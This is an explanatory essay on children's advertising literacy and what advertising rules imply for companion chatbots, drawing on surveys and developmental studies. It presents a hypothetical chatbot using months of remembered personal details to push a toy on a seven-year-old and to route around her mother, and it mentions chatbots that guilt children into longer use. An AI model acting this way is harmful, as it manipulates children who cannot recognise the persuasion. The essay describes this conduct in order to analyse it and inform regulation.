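# What restrictions on advertising to children imply for persuasive conversational AI

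## How does an AI system that befriends a child differ from an advertisement?

Many countries restrict advertising to children, especially on television. One reason is that a young child often does not recognise an attempt to persuade her, and so cannot discount it as an adult might. ("Child" here means someone under 13, unless a law or study sets another age; a minor is anyone under 18.) Chatbots raise a similar worry for a different reason. A chatbot can answer a child at any hour, remember what she told it last week and stay friendly throughout, so over some months she may come to trust it. If she then wants or believes something because the chatbot suggested it, it is not obvious whether this is the kind of influence that advertising rules are meant to prevent.

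### The terms

Marketing textbooks usually define advertising as paid promotion by an identifiable sponsor through a mass medium. Online advertising has weakened the "mass" element because it can target individuals. The elements that still matter most for the rules are that a business is behind the message and that it has something to sell.

Selling intent is the aim of getting someone to buy a product. Persuasive intent is the broader aim of changing what someone thinks or feels so that they act differently. A cereal commercial has both, while an anti-smoking campaign has persuasive intent but no product to sell. A child may recognize only the selling intent, knowing that the cereal company wants her to buy the box without realizing that the cartoon animal is there to make her want it.

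In 1994 the consumer researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright gave the name "persuasion knowledge" to what people know about how and why others try to persuade them, and about how to respond. In their model, the target of a persuasion attempt has this knowledge as well as knowledge of the product and the persuader. People build up persuasion knowledge over years, from their own encounters and from hearing others talk about advertisers and salespeople. It changes how they interpret a remark. When a shop assistant praises a customer's taste, the customer may hear a compliment, but once she recognises a sales tactic, she hears part of a pitch and can decide how to respond. Friestad and Wright did not equate persuasion knowledge with resistance, and a customer who recognises the tactic may still buy. Advertising literacy is persuasion knowledge applied to advertising, which means recognising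 advertisements, understanding their aims and judging them critically.

A parasocial relationship is a lasting, one-sided sense of friendship with a media figure or character. Donald Horton and Richard Wohl introduced the idea in 1956 to describe how viewers felt about people on television. A viewer may warm to a presenter who talks to the camera as if to a friend, but the presenter does not know that the viewer exists. A chatbot at least appears to know that the child exists, because it replies and uses the child's name. Persuasion through relationship is influence that works because the listener trusts, likes or is attached to the speaker, and it covers both cases.

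A companion chatbot is a conversational AI system that a company designs, or that people use, for friendship, emotional support or romance, so the term can include a general-purpose assistant. *Talking to machines*, by Australia's online safety regulator eSafety, distinguishes companions, which companies present as sources of connection, from assistants, which they present as tools for tasks and learning, but adds that the boundary is blurring as both acquire memory and personalisation. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study for the Virginia legislature, rejects the distinction for policy purposes, arguing that the risks come from the underlying technology and design features, whatever the product's label. Children's habits support that view. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a survey of Americans aged 9 to 17, found that they most often named ChatGPT, a general-purpose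 assistant, as their main AI tool, and one respondent wrote, "ChatGPT is my friend."

### Three kinds of influence

In conversational advertising, a company pays a chatbot's operator to put a promotion in the chatbot's replies or alongside them. Several large AI companies already sell this kind of advertising, or probably do.

A chatbot's messages can also advertise the chatbot itself. Its operator may earn money when a user subscribes, buys an extra feature or stays longer. A character that tells a child it will be lonely when she goes to bed is promoting more conversation. JCOTS lists prolonged conversations and weak mechanisms for ending them among the design features that researchers associate with emotional risk, though it finds little evidence so far that such features cause harm across the population.

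A chatbot can also shape what a child believes or does when nothing is for sale, as when she asks whether to forgive a friend or whether ghosts are real and takes the answer as settled. The term "persuasive intent" fits these cases poorly because it implies that somebody has an aim, and the operator may never have thought about ghosts. Friestad and Wright's model has the same difficulty, since it relies on the target working out what the persuader wants. Even a child who understood advertisers perfectly could not use that understanding here, because there is no advertiser.

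Legislators wrote advertising law for paid messages. It covers some of what a chatbot does to sell itself, since an offer to upgrade for ten dollars a month is a sales message on almost any definition. It is much harder to apply to a system that only keeps the child talking, and it mostly doesn't cover attempts to influence the child's beliefs or conduct. Some countries do regulate political or religious advertisements, but those are paid messages too. *The Persuasion Pipeline* (Kopp, 2026) makes a similar diagnosis of the American rules now in force, describing them as built around personal data, consent notices and separate, recognisable advertisements. Kopp works for the Center for Digital Democracy, an advocacy group that wants stronger regulation, but one can doubt her remedies and still accept this point, because rules about advertisements apply only where there is an advertisement.

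### One toy, promoted three ways

Suppose a company wants to sell a plush dragon to a seven-year-old girl.

On Saturday morning, a thirty-second advertisement for a toy dragon interrupts a girl's cartoon. Two children she has never seen fly the dragon around a bedroom while a voice gives its name and price, and then the cartoon resumes.

Or the presenter of her favourite programme, whom she has watched every afternoon for a year, holds up the dragon on set and calls it the best present she ever had. This is host-selling, in which a character or presenter promotes a product during, just before or just after their own children's programme.

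Or the girl has been talking for months to a chatbot with a name and a character. She is too young for the most popular chatbots, which set a minimum age of 13, but she may have a parent's account or a talking toy. SickKids' *The Rise of AI Companions*, a policy brief from a Toronto children's hospital, notes that manufacturers already build chatbots into interactive toys. The system has stored her birthday, her love of purple and the fact that her brother broke her last dragon. Three weeks before the birthday, it asks what she is hoping for. She isn't sure. It mentions a dragon that comes in purple. When she replies that her mother will think it costs too much, it suggests asking her grandmother.

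| | Television spot | Programme host | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who speaks? | Actors and an announcer she does not know | A presenter she knows and likes, who does not know her | A software character she has talked with for months |
| Who pays? | The toy company pays the broadcaster | The toy company pays the broadcaster, the producer or the presenter | Perhaps the toy company, perhaps nobody; the operator may also earn from subscriptions or longer use |
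| What marks it as advertising? | The break in the cartoon, the change of scene and voice | Very little, unless the programme adds a notice | A label, if the toy company paid and the operator added one; otherwise nothing |
| Does it adapt to her? | No, every viewer sees the same film | No, every viewer hears the same words | Yes, to what she says now and to what she said in earlier conversations |

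The chatbot differs most on payment. An investigator could ask to see a contract for the spot or the presenter's recommendation. The sentence about the purple dragon might come from a paid placement, or from a commission the operator earns on each sale. The developers might have tuned the system to keep the girl talking about things she enjoys, or the model may have matched a common toy to what she had told it. The words on her screen could be identical in all of these cases, and neither she nor her mother could tell them apart by reading.

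A chatbot that befriends a child differs from an advertisement because it can adapt to the child over many conversations, remember her, and persuade her outside an obvious sales setting. A good toy shop assistant also watches a child's face and changes approach, but has only ten minutes, stands in what is plainly a shop, and has probably forgotten the child by evening. Affection for the speaker does not set the chatbot apart, since children can feel it for an advertisement's presenter too.

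Kopp attributes the novelty of these systems mainly to a combination of abilities. The system detects a user's hesitations, questions and moods and adjusts its approach at once. It remembers what worked and uses it in the next conversation. It can also vary how it persuades, telling one child that the toy is nearly sold out and another that all her friends have one. The suggestion about the grandmother is a small example of this, because the approach changes while the product stays the same. However, this account describes what such systems can do and does not establish how often a chatbot does any of it with a seven-year-old.

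### How many children use chatbots?

Most American teenagers have used a chatbot. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17, conducted in September and October 2025. It found that 64% used chatbots and that about three in ten of all teenagers used them daily. In a Common Sense Media survey from March 2026, 71% of those aged 13 to 15 and 77% of those aged 16 and 17 had ever used one. Use probably grew between the two surveys, but the comparison can't prove it because their wording and samples differ.

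In the same March survey, the figure for children aged 9 to 12 was 58%. In the latest American count, nearly half of that age group had used a chatbot or companion, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), which presents an October 2026 report on 1,211 people aged 9 to 17. The share rises from 36% at age nine to 55% at eleven and 73% at thirteen. The most likely reason the October figure is lower is that Common Sense Media (2026) designed the survey to measure how young people spend their free time, which would leave out much of their use for school. By either figure, an official minimum age of 13 is not keeping younger children out.

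Researchers know much less about seven-year-olds. The surveys that question children directly start at age eight or nine, so information about younger children comes from parents. THE Journal's *Research* (2025) reported that one in three Americans aged eight and under in a Common Sense Media study used AI for learning, but this figure doesn't measure how many talk to it as a friend. Parents may also underestimate their children's use. In the Pew survey, about half of parents said their teenager used chatbots, while 64% of teenagers said they did.

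In Britain, *Children’s Online Experiences*, published in May 2026 by the communications regulator Ofcom, found that 56% of 8- to 17-year-olds had used some kind of AI. The Independent's *Third of children who use AI chatbots* reported in early 2026 on a poll for the phone company Vodafone, which found that 81% of 11- to 16-year-olds used chatbots.

Estimates of how many young people use a chatbot for company are much further apart. In the Pew survey, 16% of American teenagers had used one for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. By contrast, NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) describes a survey of 5,500 American students aged 9 to 17 by the JED Foundation, a mental health charity. Nearly two-thirds used chatbots both for schoolwork and for company or help at moments of stress, loneliness or worry. This category is very broad and would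 presumably include a 15-year-old who told NPR that, before a chemistry test, he kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK.

A much-quoted figure from 2025 has a similar weakness. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* reported that 72% of American teenagers had used AI companions, and that over half used them at least a few times a month. The psychologist Jacqueline Nesi, quoted in the Spark & Stitch Institute's *New Data Reveals How and Why Teens Are Turning to AI Companions*, thought the numbers might be slightly inflated if respondents had counted any chatbot as a companion.

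The numbers are much lower when the questions are narrower. Ofcom found that 11% of young AI users, or about 6% of all British 8- to 17-year-olds, had used AI as someone to talk to or "as a friend". In Common Sense Media's March 2026 survey, 37% of AI users aged 9 to 17 had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI (29% of those aged 9 to 12). A quarter of the users who had done so, or roughly 8% of everyone surveyed, sometimes felt that AI understood them better than most people did. The two questions measure different things, but the results suggest that a minority of children, though still a great many, have something like a friendship with a chatbot. The figures also depend on wording. In the Vodafone poll, 31% of users agreed that they would describe a chatbot as like a friend, which is an easier statement to agree with.

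Most young users do not seem especially attached to chatbots. In the October survey, 4% of young people named ChatGPT as the one platform they could not live without, while 66% of those aged 9 to 12 named YouTube. Attachment seems to be concentrated among children who are already struggling. Internet Matters' *New report reveals how risky and unchecked AI chatbots are*, on British 9- to 17-year-olds in 2025, found that half of vulnerable children said talking to a chatbot felt like talking to a friend, and 16% said they used one because they wanted a friend. In the March 2026 survey, 14% of the Americans who often felt lonely said they would take their feelings or personal problems to a chatbot before any person, compared with 3% of those who hardly ever or never felt lonely.

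## At what age do children recognise an attempt to persuade them?

Children are usually said to understand the persuasive intent of television advertising from about the age of eight. A 2004 report for the American Psychological Association by Dale Kunkel and colleagues gave this age and found no evidence that children understood persuasive intent any earlier, according to *Children's recognition of advertisements on television and on Web pages* (Blades, Oates and Li, 2013). But this one age covers several abilities that children acquire years apart. Many four-year-olds can tell that an advertisement has interrupted the cartoon, while many twelve-year-olds cannot explain that it is meant to change how they feel about the product.

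### From spotting an advertisement to knowing its tactics

A child first has to tell an advertisement from a programme. In 1982 Levin, Petros and Petrella played a videotape of ten-second extracts to children aged 3, 4 and 5, who had to say which were advertisements. The three-year-olds did better than chance and the five-year-olds were right about 80% of the time, according to Ali's psychology thesis, *The development of children's understanding of advertisements on television and the Internet* (2008).

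Children can pass such a test with little understanding. In a similar test by Bijmolt, Claassen and Brus (1998), 90% of children aged 5 to 8 could pick out the advertisements, but only 8% of the 5- and 6-year-olds could say how an advertisement differs from a programme. In *Research on Child Development* (2009), a paper for a meeting on digital marketing, the developmental psychologist Louis Moses explains that a child can tell the two apart by length or sound alone.

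In *Children's understanding of the selling versus persuasive intent of junk food advertising*, Carter, Patterson and colleagues (2011) showed a McDonald's commercial to 594 children aged 4 to 12 at ten primary schools in Perth, Australia. The children chose a picture to show what television advertising is for, and also discussed the question in groups of three or four. A majority recognised the selling intent by age 7 or 8, and 90% did by 11 or 12.

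Children found it much harder to recognise persuasive intent, which here means the aim of getting children to like McDonald's. Only 40% of the 11- and 12-year-olds in Perth showed that they were aware of it.

A figure like 40% is hard to judge without knowing how adults would do. In *Comparing children's and adults' cognitive advertising competences in the Netherlands*, Rozendaal, Buijzen and Valkenburg (2010) gave a computer-assisted survey to 294 children aged 8 to 12 and 198 adults aged 18 to 30. By about 9 or 10, most children could recognise advertisements as well as adults could. At 12 they still lagged behind adults in understanding both selling and persuasive intent, and here too children understood selling intent before persuasive intent.

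The Amsterdam research group CcaM (2012) lists six advertising tactics that the same three researchers chose for another study: repeating the advertisement, demonstrating the product, suggesting that popular children have it, humour, celebrities and free gifts. Ali, citing a 1999 review by the consumer researcher Deborah Roedder John, says children do not generally know about advertisers' tactics until they are about twelve.

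### How researchers arrived at eight

Most of the evidence for "about eight" comes from interviews, and the estimate depends a good deal on how researchers score the answers. Thomas Robertson and John Rossiter's 1974 study is among the most cited. Rossiter's dissertation from the same project, *Children's Susceptibility to Television Advertising* (1974), describes the interviews in detail. A week before Christmas 1972, graduate students questioned 289 boys in the first, third and fifth grades (roughly ages 6 to 11) of five Catholic schools in Philadelphia. They asked six open questions, including why commercials are on television and what they try to get you to do, and followed up with "why?" or "what else?" until a boy had nothing to add. Three coders then scored the transcripts.

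By the study's broader count, 53% of first-graders, 87% of third-graders and 99% of fifth-graders attributed persuasive intent to commercials. Third-graders are eight or nine, so these numbers fit the usual answer very well. However, Rossiter gave credit for answers such as "They make you buy toys", which shows a grasp of selling intent in the sense used here. For the higher score, a boy had to describe what the seller was trying to do. One boy who did so explained that commercials try to get people interested in a product because that makes it easier to sell. Only 15% of first-graders, 24% of third-graders and 32% of fifth-graders reached this level. The figure for the fifth-graders is not far from the 40% that Carter and colleagues found in Perth almost forty years later.

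Even fewer boys noticed the tactics. When asked whether they believed commercials, 2% of the first-graders, 8% of the third-graders and 22% of the fifth-graders mentioned staging or distortion. One boy noticed that the G.I. Joe commercials put a stream in the backyard, which he thought "kind of impossible".

In 2002, Caroline Oates, Mark Blades and Barrie Gunter showed children aged 6, 8 and 10 a cartoon interrupted by advertisements for unfamiliar sweets, bubble gum and a fruit drink. The next day, they asked the children what the advertisements were for. According to Ali, only a quarter of the 8-year-olds and a third of the 10-year-olds understood the persuasive intent. On this evidence, some children begin to understand it at about eight, but most still do not at ten.

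Ali writes that in no interview study did more than half of the children under eight give appropriate answers about persuasive intent. Rossiter's broader count is a narrow exception, at 53% of first-graders, and it comes from the same transcripts as the 15% figure.

### Pointing instead of explaining

A six-year-old may understand more than she can put into words. In 1980 Donohue, Henke and Donohue tried to test children's understanding without making them explain it. They showed children a cereal advertisement and asked them to point to the picture of what the character in it wanted them to do. One picture showed a shopping trip and the other a child watching television. Three-quarters of the 2- and 3-year-olds pointed to the shopping trip, as did nearly all the 6-year-olds.

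The picture test is weak evidence that two-year-olds understand advertising and that the interviews were therefore badly wrong. A child who points at random will be right half the time, and nobody checked whether the shopping picture was simply more attractive. Carole Macklin repeated the experiment in 1985 with thirty children aged 3 to 5 and got a similar result. Ali points out that only the shopping picture included the cereal packet in both studies, so a child could have been matching one packet to another. When Macklin offered four pictures, one of which showed the product without a shopping trip, preschoolers did worse than chance. In 1987 she let children walk to a pretend shop, kitchen or hot-dog stand instead of choosing a picture, and the five-year-olds did only slightly better than chance.

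A 1983 thesis by Ballard-Campbell avoided the packet problem by showing the advertised toy in all three photographs. Success then depended heavily on age. When the children were also asked to explain what the advertisements were for, about three in four succeeded at age 8, one in five at age 6 and fewer than one in ten at age 4. They did almost as well in words as they had by pointing, which suggests that a lack of words did not hold the younger children back.

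The best-known recent evidence on the other side comes from *Children's understanding of advertising* (Owen, Auty and colleagues, 2007). The researchers asked 136 children aged 7 and 10 what advertising was for, then showed them pictures of possible reasons. Only 19% of the 7-year-olds showed awareness of persuasive intent in words, but 60% pointed to a picture of a child shaking a piggy bank to buy the product. The researchers concluded that 7-year-olds have an implicit understanding that they cannot put into words. Ali objects that the children could choose as many pictures as they liked and seem to have chosen about two of the four on average, so about 50% would have picked the piggy bank by guessing. The piggy bank picture also shows a wish to buy something, which is closer to selling intent than to persuasive intent.

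| Non-verbal test | Age | What children chose from | Expected from guessing | Gave the expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donohue and colleagues (1980) | 2–3 | Two pictures | 50% | About 75% |
| Macklin (1985) | Preschool | Four pictures | 25% | 12% |
| Macklin (1987) | 5 | Three play areas | 33% | 40% |
| Ballard-Campbell (1983) | 4, 6 and 8 | Three photographs | 33% | About 10%, 33% and 80% |
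| Bijmolt and colleagues (1998) | 5–8 | Three pictures, two of them counted as correct | 67% | 69% |
| Owen and colleagues (2007) | 7 | Four pictures, with several choices allowed | About 50% | 60% |

None of the earlier picture studies had a control group, so Ali added one. She showed British and Indonesian children aged 4 to 9 either an advertisement or a programme, then asked them to point to the part of a doll's house set (a shop, kitchen, dining room, living room or garden) where the advertisement or programme was meant to make the doll go. As in the interviews, children understood the purpose of advertising only from about 7 or 8.

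Pine and Veasey (2003), in *Conceptualising and assessing young children's knowledge of television advertising*, used a task that had the advantage of being about people. They told 73 English children aged 4 to 10 that a new teacher would choose one child to look after a baby rabbit, and asked each child what one thing they would tell the teacher about themselves. Only 8 of the 30 youngest said something that would help their case, compared with about three-quarters of those aged 6 and over. Yet all 30 agreed that a girl who said she was very good at looking after things would be chosen, and 25 thought that a girl who said she forgot to do things would not. Children of every age also judged that a character in a cereal advertisement was likely to praise the cereal and unlikely to criticise it.

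Pine and Veasey infer that children understand the bias in promotional messages implicitly at 4 or 5 and can express it at 6 or 7. The rabbit task doesn't quite show this, because a four-year-old could answer correctly just by knowing that a forgetful girl would be a bad choice to look after a rabbit, without thinking about how anyone was presenting herself. And a child who has seen hundreds of cereal advertisements may know what the characters say without knowing why they say it.

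Zarouali, De Pauw and colleagues (2018), in *Considering Children's Advertising Literacy from a Methodological Point of View*, suspect that interviews and picture questionnaires have overestimated what preschoolers understand. They also distinguish what a child knows about advertising in general from what she brings to mind while watching a particular advertisement. Asking her "what are advertisements for?" measures her general knowledge, but outside the laboratory she needs to bring that knowledge to mind without being prompted.

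### Piaget's stages and theory of mind

The traditional explanation for these ages comes from the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who described children's thinking as passing through a fixed sequence of stages. Until about seven, children are what he called egocentric: they have difficulty taking another person's point of view. They can therefore recognise an advertisement by how it looks but struggle to see it as the advertiser does. Between about seven and eleven they begin to reason about the message, and from about twelve they can analyse it critically. In 1981 Deborah Roedder proposed a variant based on memory, in which children between seven and eleven can use what they know when prompted but seldom retrieve it unprompted.

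Developmental stages are convenient for setting a legal age limit. Pine and Veasey note that Sweden based its ban on advertising to children under 12 on a 1994 research review by Erling Bjurström. They also argue that developmental psychologists have largely abandoned age-related stages. In their view, a child of any age has several ways of thinking about the same problem and gradually comes to rely on the better ones.

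Louis Moses and Dare Baldwin offered a different account in 2005. They started from research on theory of mind, meaning a person's understanding that she and other people have beliefs, desires and intentions. By two, children know that someone else may want something different from what they want. By four or five they understand that a person can believe something false. Between five and seven they begin to grasp beliefs about beliefs, and to see that people interpret what they are told in the light of their own preferences. From this sequence Moses and Baldwin worked out when a child should be able to understand each part of a sales pitch. Moses sets out the predictions as follows:

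- at three, that the marketer wants to sell something and is trying to get her to buy it;
- between three and five, that the marketer is giving information, some of which may mislead her;
- between four and six, that the marketer is trying to change what she wants or believes;
- between six and eight, that the marketer gives a biased account in order to promote the product.

Moses stresses that these are the earliest ages under ideal conditions, with very simple advertisements and several explicit clues to what the marketer wants. He argues that a child probably has all the concepts she needs by seven or eight, and that if she fails to see through an advertisement at ten, it is because she did not use them. He attributes much of this failure to executive functioning, the skills people use to control their attention and impulses, which continue to develop through adolescence. A child may be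 absorbed in the cartoon animal, lose track of a disclaimer when the next image appears, or know that the claim is exaggerated and want the toy anyway.

The two accounts agree that children understand a good deal about persuasion by the age of eight, but disagree about why a child might fail to recognise it. If a six-year-old lacks the concept of persuasion, explaining the advertisement to her will do little good. If she has the concept but does not apply it, a clear reminder might help, and even a twelve-year-old who can explain persuasion in an interview might miss it in a confusing setting.

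Some evidence supports Moses and Baldwin. Among primary-school children, those with a better-developed theory of mind understand selling intent better, even after allowing for age and language ability. The evidence is weaker for the earliest ages Moses and Baldwin proposed. Ali's doll's house task used short, ordinary advertisements and did not require children to explain anything, but four- and five-year-olds still showed no understanding. A defender could fairly reply that the advertisements gave too few clues to the marketer's aims to count as ideal conditions, but that reply makes the prediction difficult to test. The claim that older children often fail to use what they know has much better evidence, most of it from advertising outside television.

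### When the advertisement does not look like one

Television advertisements are unusually easy to recognise. Blades and colleagues note that they are short, come in groups, recur through the week, and have their own voiceovers, jingles and pace of editing, and that some countries require or use a separator before the break. Even small changes to this format make advertisements harder for children to recognise. In 1988 Kunkel showed children aged 4 to 5 and 7 to 8 cartoons whose characters also appeared in the cereal advertisement. In one, the Flintstones interrupted their own programme to promote Fruity Pebbles. Both age groups found it harder to tell the advertisement from the programme than when the characters were different.

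Web pages lack most of the clues that help children recognise advertisements. Ali, Blades and colleagues showed children in Britain and Indonesia printed copies of invented web pages containing 27 advertisements and asked them to point to any they saw. Six-year-olds found just over a quarter of the advertisements, 8-year-olds about half and 10-year-olds about three-quarters. Adults found all 27 and never pointed to anything else. The Indonesian children had much less experience of the web but did about as well as British children of the same age.

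Comparing the quarter of web advertisements that six-year-olds found with the 80% that five-year-olds identified on television exaggerates the difference. In the television test, children only had to say whether each extract was an advertisement or a programme, so they could have been right about half the time by guessing. On the web pages, they had to search among several images. Some of the difference must still be real, because the adults had no trouble with the same pages.

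In a further experiment in China, researchers asked children and adults why they had picked out an image as an advertisement. Adults mentioned its wording, its persuasive character or its contrast with the rest of the page. The 7-year-olds, who found about half the advertisements, mostly said that they were guessing, liked the picture or thought they had seen it before, although the researchers had invented all the advertisements. All the 9- to 11-year-olds, questioned separately, could explain what advertising is for, but some still missed advertisements on the page. In this experiment understanding came before recognition, whereas research on television had found the opposite order.

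Advertisements in search results are even harder for children to recognise. In *Children's ability to identify search engine advertisements in China and the UK*, Fu (2019) showed children mock search results pages, half with text advertisements and half with picture advertisements, and found that they could recognise most of the advertisements only by age 12. Fu separately surveyed 404 Chinese children aged 5 to 11, who generally did not understand that companies pay for some results to appear.

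Studies of games and films show a similar effect of age, according to *Advertising and Young People's Critical Reasoning Abilities* (Packer, Croker and colleagues, 2022), a systematic review of 38 articles, but the review gives no comparable percentages for them. An (2019) showed 556 South Korean children aged 7 to 11 pictures from an advergame, a game made to promote a company's products, in this case a coffee chain's ice cream and sandwiches. The second- and third-graders were less likely than the fourth- and fifth-graders to recognise it as advertising. Hudders and Cauberghe (2018) showed 180 Belgian children a four-minute excerpt from an *Alvin and the Chipmunks* film containing 90 seconds of promotion for the Wii games console. Those aged 10 to 12 identified the commercial content better than those aged 7 to 9.

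### What carries over to a conversation

None of these experiments involved a conversation with a machine, so we can only infer what they imply for chatbots. The ages at which children can tell an advertisement from a programme are the least applicable, because they depend on jingles, breaks and changes of scene, whereas a chatbot can suggest a product in the same voice or typeface it uses to help with spelling. The results for web pages and search engines are a better guide, but they may still overestimate how well children would recognise advertising by a chatbot, because those advertisements had their own space on the page. An operator could label paid suggestions, but children might not notice or understand the label.

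Understanding other people's intentions is more likely to carry over to chatbots, because children do not learn it from advertisements. A seven-year-old girl knows that her brother may be praising the smaller slice of cake because he wants the larger one. To apply this understanding to a chatbot, she would have to believe that it can have aims, or realise that the company behind it does, and children's beliefs about AI vary. Fu's questionnaire gives little reason to expect the second, since children who do not realise that companies pay for places in a list of search results are unlikely to suspect that a company has paid for a chatbot's friendly remark.

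Moses's argument about attention may apply especially strongly to conversational AI. In 2009 he predicted that, in games and on mobile phones, children would have most difficulty when the marketing was incidental to something they were enjoying, when nobody argued explicitly for the product, and when the marketer could tailor the approach to the individual. All three are true of the chatbot that remembers the broken dragon. He also doubted that experience with one medium would transfer quickly to another, so a child who had learned to distrust television commercials might have to learn that distrust again in a new medium.

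She can ask the chatbot why it is suggesting the dragon, which she can't do with a commercial. An honest answer could help her by supplying the sort of explicit clue that Moses and Baldwin had in mind. But she would have to think to ask, and the chatbot would have to identify the reason correctly and disclose it.

Age eight is therefore a poor guide to when children can recognise persuasion by a chatbot. The search-engine results indicate an age closer to twelve for paid suggestions, and even that may be too low when the suggestions aren't labelled as paid. The studies don't establish an age for cases where nobody has paid and the chatbot is only keeping the child company, because each study involved a persuader with something to gain, either a company selling cereal or a child hoping to look after a rabbit.

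## Does recognising persuasion protect children from it?

Restrictions on advertising to children usually stop at a certain age, on the assumption that a child who understands what an advertisement is for can resist it. Nairn (2009), in *Changing the Rules of the Game*, a memo on digital marketing, calls this the search for a "magic age". On this view, children have the thinking skills to resist advertising by about 13, so it is fair to advertise to anyone older. COPPA, the American law on children's online privacy, covers only children under 13. Coca-Cola and Cadbury relied on the same reasoning when they said they did not target children under 12.

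Adults understand advertising better than children do, yet companies spend enormous sums on persuading adults. Understanding evidently does not make people immune, but it might make them harder to persuade. Testing this requires measuring both what a child understands and how much an advertisement affects her. Rozendaal, Buijzen and Valkenburg pointed out in *Do children's cognitive advertising defenses reduce their desire for advertised products?* (2009) that researchers had for decades mostly studied one or the other.

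### How much does advertising change children's attitudes?

The systematic review by Packer and colleagues is the fullest attempt to bring the two together. It covers 38 articles, all published since 2010, which describe 39 experiments with participants aged 4 to 18. Most of the advertisements were for unhealthy food, and seven experiments used advertisements for e-cigarettes. Nine studies were similar enough to pool into a single estimate in a meta-analysis. These studies compared children who saw an advertisement for an unhealthy product with children who saw an unrelated advertisement or none, and measured how much they liked the brand or product.

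The children who saw the advertisement liked the product more than those who didn't, by a standardised mean difference of 0.397 (95% confidence interval 0.154 to 0.639). This is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary. It lets researchers combine studies that used different rating scales. If scores follow a bell curve, the average child who saw the advertisement liked the product more than about 65% of the children who didn't see it, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The confidence interval corresponds to a range of about 56% to 74%.

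However, Packer and colleagues estimate that 91% of the variation in the nine studies' results came from real differences between the studies, such as different products, formats and ages, rather than from chance. The figure of 0.397 therefore averages quite different effects, and a particular advertisement could easily have no effect or a much larger one. Among the controlled studies they could not pool, seven found that advertising improved attitudes and five found no difference.

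Digital and non-digital advertisements had almost the same average effect (0.35 and 0.36), although children generally understood the digital ones less well. If understanding protected children strongly, the digital advertisements should have had a larger effect. This is only weak evidence against strong protection, because the two groups of studies also differed in other ways.

### Are children who understand more influenced less?

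An advertisement can raise the average rating even if it did not influence the children who recognised its persuasive intent. Seven studies in the review provide more direct evidence because they tested whether understanding affected children's attitudes. Five found that it did not, and two found some sign that it did. Packer and colleagues conclude that understanding gave no protection, but they could not pool the results on understanding because the studies measured it too differently. They also could not pool the evidence on the influence of age.

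The five negative results are weaker evidence than their number suggests. In Hudders and Cauberghe's experiment with the *Alvin and the Chipmunks* film, only 1% of the children aged 7 to 9 and 12% of those aged 10 to 12 understood the persuasive intent, so the researchers had little chance of detecting any benefit from understanding it. Persuasion knowledge was also very low in every group in an American study of a cereal company's game. In a third study, of 98 Dutch teenagers who played a pizza-making game, the branded game did not improve their attitude to the brand, so there was no effect for understanding to reduce.

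Other results suggest that understanding persuasive intent can help under some conditions. In *Children's Responses to Traditional Versus Hybrid Advertising Formats*, Verhellen, Oates and De Pelsmacker (2014) studied 125 Belgian children aged 11 to 14 in five groups. One group saw a television advertisement for ice lollies, one saw a trailer for the brand's website, one played its advergame, one saw the trailer and then played the game, and a control group saw no advertising. Among those who saw the trailer and then played the game, children who did not understand the persuasive intent liked the brand more than those who did. This comparison divided a group of about 25 children in two, so a few unusual children could have produced the difference.

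In *When persuasive intent and product's healthiness make a difference for young consumers* (2018), Tarabashkina, Quester and colleagues showed 175 children in Australia, aged 7 to 13, a pop-up advertisement for a biscuit three times during ten minutes of web searching. Children who understood that the advertisement was meant to influence them and also thought the biscuit unhealthy were less keen on it. This makes sense if recognising persuasion gives a child a reason to discount the message but not to refuse the product.

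Rozendaal, Buijzen and Valkenburg had also found mixed results in their survey of 296 Dutch children aged 8 to 12. The more often children watched programmes surrounded by advertising, the more often they wanted the kinds of product advertised. Neither recognising advertisements nor understanding their selling intent affected this link. Understanding persuasive intent weakened the link among children aged 10 to 12 but strengthened it among the younger ones. The researchers suggest that younger children who know more about advertising take in its content more easily but do not yet argue with it.

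This survey is better evidence against a simple rule than for the idea that children are protected from age ten. It shows only correlations, so it can't establish whether the advertising made children want the products. Children were also credited with understanding persuasive intent if they answered yes when asked whether a commercial wanted them to like the product, so a child who said yes to everything would have scored full marks. Of several such tests, only the one for age reached statistical significance, and only narrowly.

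### Having the knowledge and using it

Moses argued that children often fail to recognise persuasion because they don't use what they know, and they may fail to resist it for the same reason. In *Reconsidering advertising literacy as a defense against advertising effects*, Rozendaal, Lapierre and colleagues (2011) distinguish knowledge of advertising from advertising literacy performance, their term for using that knowledge while an advertisement is on. Much modern advertising appeals to feelings, and children watch it without thinking hard, so they are unlikely to use what they know. Like Moses, the researchers point to immature executive functioning, and they add that children are still learning to control their emotions.

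Some evidence supports the part about control. Lapierre (2013), in *Development and Persuasion Processing*, studied 79 American children aged 6 to 9 and their parents. Children who struggled to control their reactions to exciting things asked for more products and argued with their parents more about these requests. Those with weaker executive functioning also asked for more. Lapierre advises caution because he tested so many hypotheses that some were likely to succeed by chance. Hoek (2020) likewise concluded that inhibitory control, the ability to hold back a first response, is important for countering advertising's effects.

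Rozendaal, Lapierre and colleagues also describe a defence that takes little effort, which they call attitudinal advertising literacy. A child who finds commercials annoying may discount one without analysing it. This could work well on television, but it depends on the child noticing something she already distrusts. The girl in the dragon example might groan whenever a toy commercial comes on, but not at the chatbot, which she has mostly found pleasant.

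### Persuasion without awareness

Nairn and the psychologist Cordelia Fine doubt that a child can always use what she knows about marketing, even when she tries. They rely on dual-process theories, which distinguish deliberate thinking from automatic processes that occur without intention or awareness. Nairn gives the example of a yogurt with the film character Shrek on the pot. Seeing it reminds a child of the film, and perhaps of a trip to the cinema with friends, and she comes to associate some of that pleasant feeling with the yogurt. Each repetition strengthens the association. Nairn and Fine call this implicit persuasion and argue that it happens whether or not the child understands or distrusts marketing.

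Experiments suggest that attitudes can change in this way. In 2008 Gibson found that pairing the Coke and Pepsi logos with pleasant or unpleasant words and images changed the automatic attitudes of people who had no strong preference between the brands. In another study, advertisements against marijuana made people's automatic attitudes to it more negative without changing the opinions they stated. Psychologists usually measure automatic attitudes by how quickly someone links a brand with pleasant words, so a change does not by itself show that the person will buy the brand.

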